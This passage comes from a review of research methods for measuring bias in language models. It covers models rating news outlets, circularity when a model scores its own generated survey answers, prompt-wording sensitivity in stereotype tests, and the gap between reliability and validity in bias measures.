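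*The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) compared three models' reliability ratings of news outlets with those of NewsGuard, a rating company. When the models erred, they tended to rate right-leaning outlets as unreliable and centrist and left-leaning ones as reliable. A model that had memorised NewsGuard's ratings would not make such one-sided errors.

### Models that grade models

Another kind of circularity arises when a language model both writes the material and scores it. In *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, Vera Pichardo (2026) studied invented survey answers that a model writes and then converts into ratings from 1 to 5. To separate the two steps, Vera Pichardo used an embedding model from another company to compare each answer with five anchor statements, one for each rating. This independent method was less accurate, giving exactly the expected rating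 65–67% of the time, compared with 87% for Claude and 83% for GPT-4o when they rated the answers directly.

In a separate experiment with 345 answers, the errors in Claude's ratings of its own text had a variance of 0.21, compared with 0.87 for the embedding method. Claude's variance might have been low because it was rating its own writing, so Vera Pichardo had GPT-4o rate the same text. The ratio of the two models' error variances was 0.93, so the low variance was not specific to a model rating its own writing. Part of the reason may be that language models are better at the task than the embedding method.

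Using a second company's model stops a model from grading itself, but it doesn't remove the influence of shared training text. Vera Pichardo acknowledges that even the embedding model may have learned from some of the same text. Shared training text also makes the close agreement between Wu's three models (correlations of 0.87 to 0.92) weaker evidence than agreement between three separate surveys would be.

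### How much does the wording matter?

A score from a single prompt may reflect that prompt's wording. In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) asked eight models whether they agreed with 200 statements containing stereotypes, using five questions with the same meaning. For 17.1% of the pairs of model and statement, the answer changed with the wording.

Some of these changes were random, because models can give different answers to the same prompt. To measure this, Gan and colleagues compared three different wordings of a request with three identical requests. Answers changed in 10.5% of cases with different wordings and 6.3% with identical ones, so rewording added about four percentage points. Changing the type of task had a larger effect. Across four formats, 9 of the 28 possible pairs of models reversed order, so which model in a pair looked more biased could depend on the format.

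A researcher can reduce this problem by spreading the same number of answers at random over many prompts and statements. When Gan and colleagues did this with 200 answers per model, the average error was 1.9 percentage points, compared with 10.6 when they used one prompt for all 200 statements. They measured the error against the average over all the prompts in that part of the study, so a small error doesn't mean that the score is valid.

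*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight models in 14 languages and found that wording, answer format and especially language could change a model's apparent political position. The study measured the models' own positions, but the same choices could also affect how models rate outlets or politicians.

A test can also be reliable without being a good measure of bias. Benosman (2025), in *Designing Psychometric Measures for LLMs*, gave ChatGPT three tests of racial bias. Each gave similar results when repeated, with correlations of 0.86 to 1.00, but the correlations between different tests were below 0.25, so they can't all have been good measures of the same bias.
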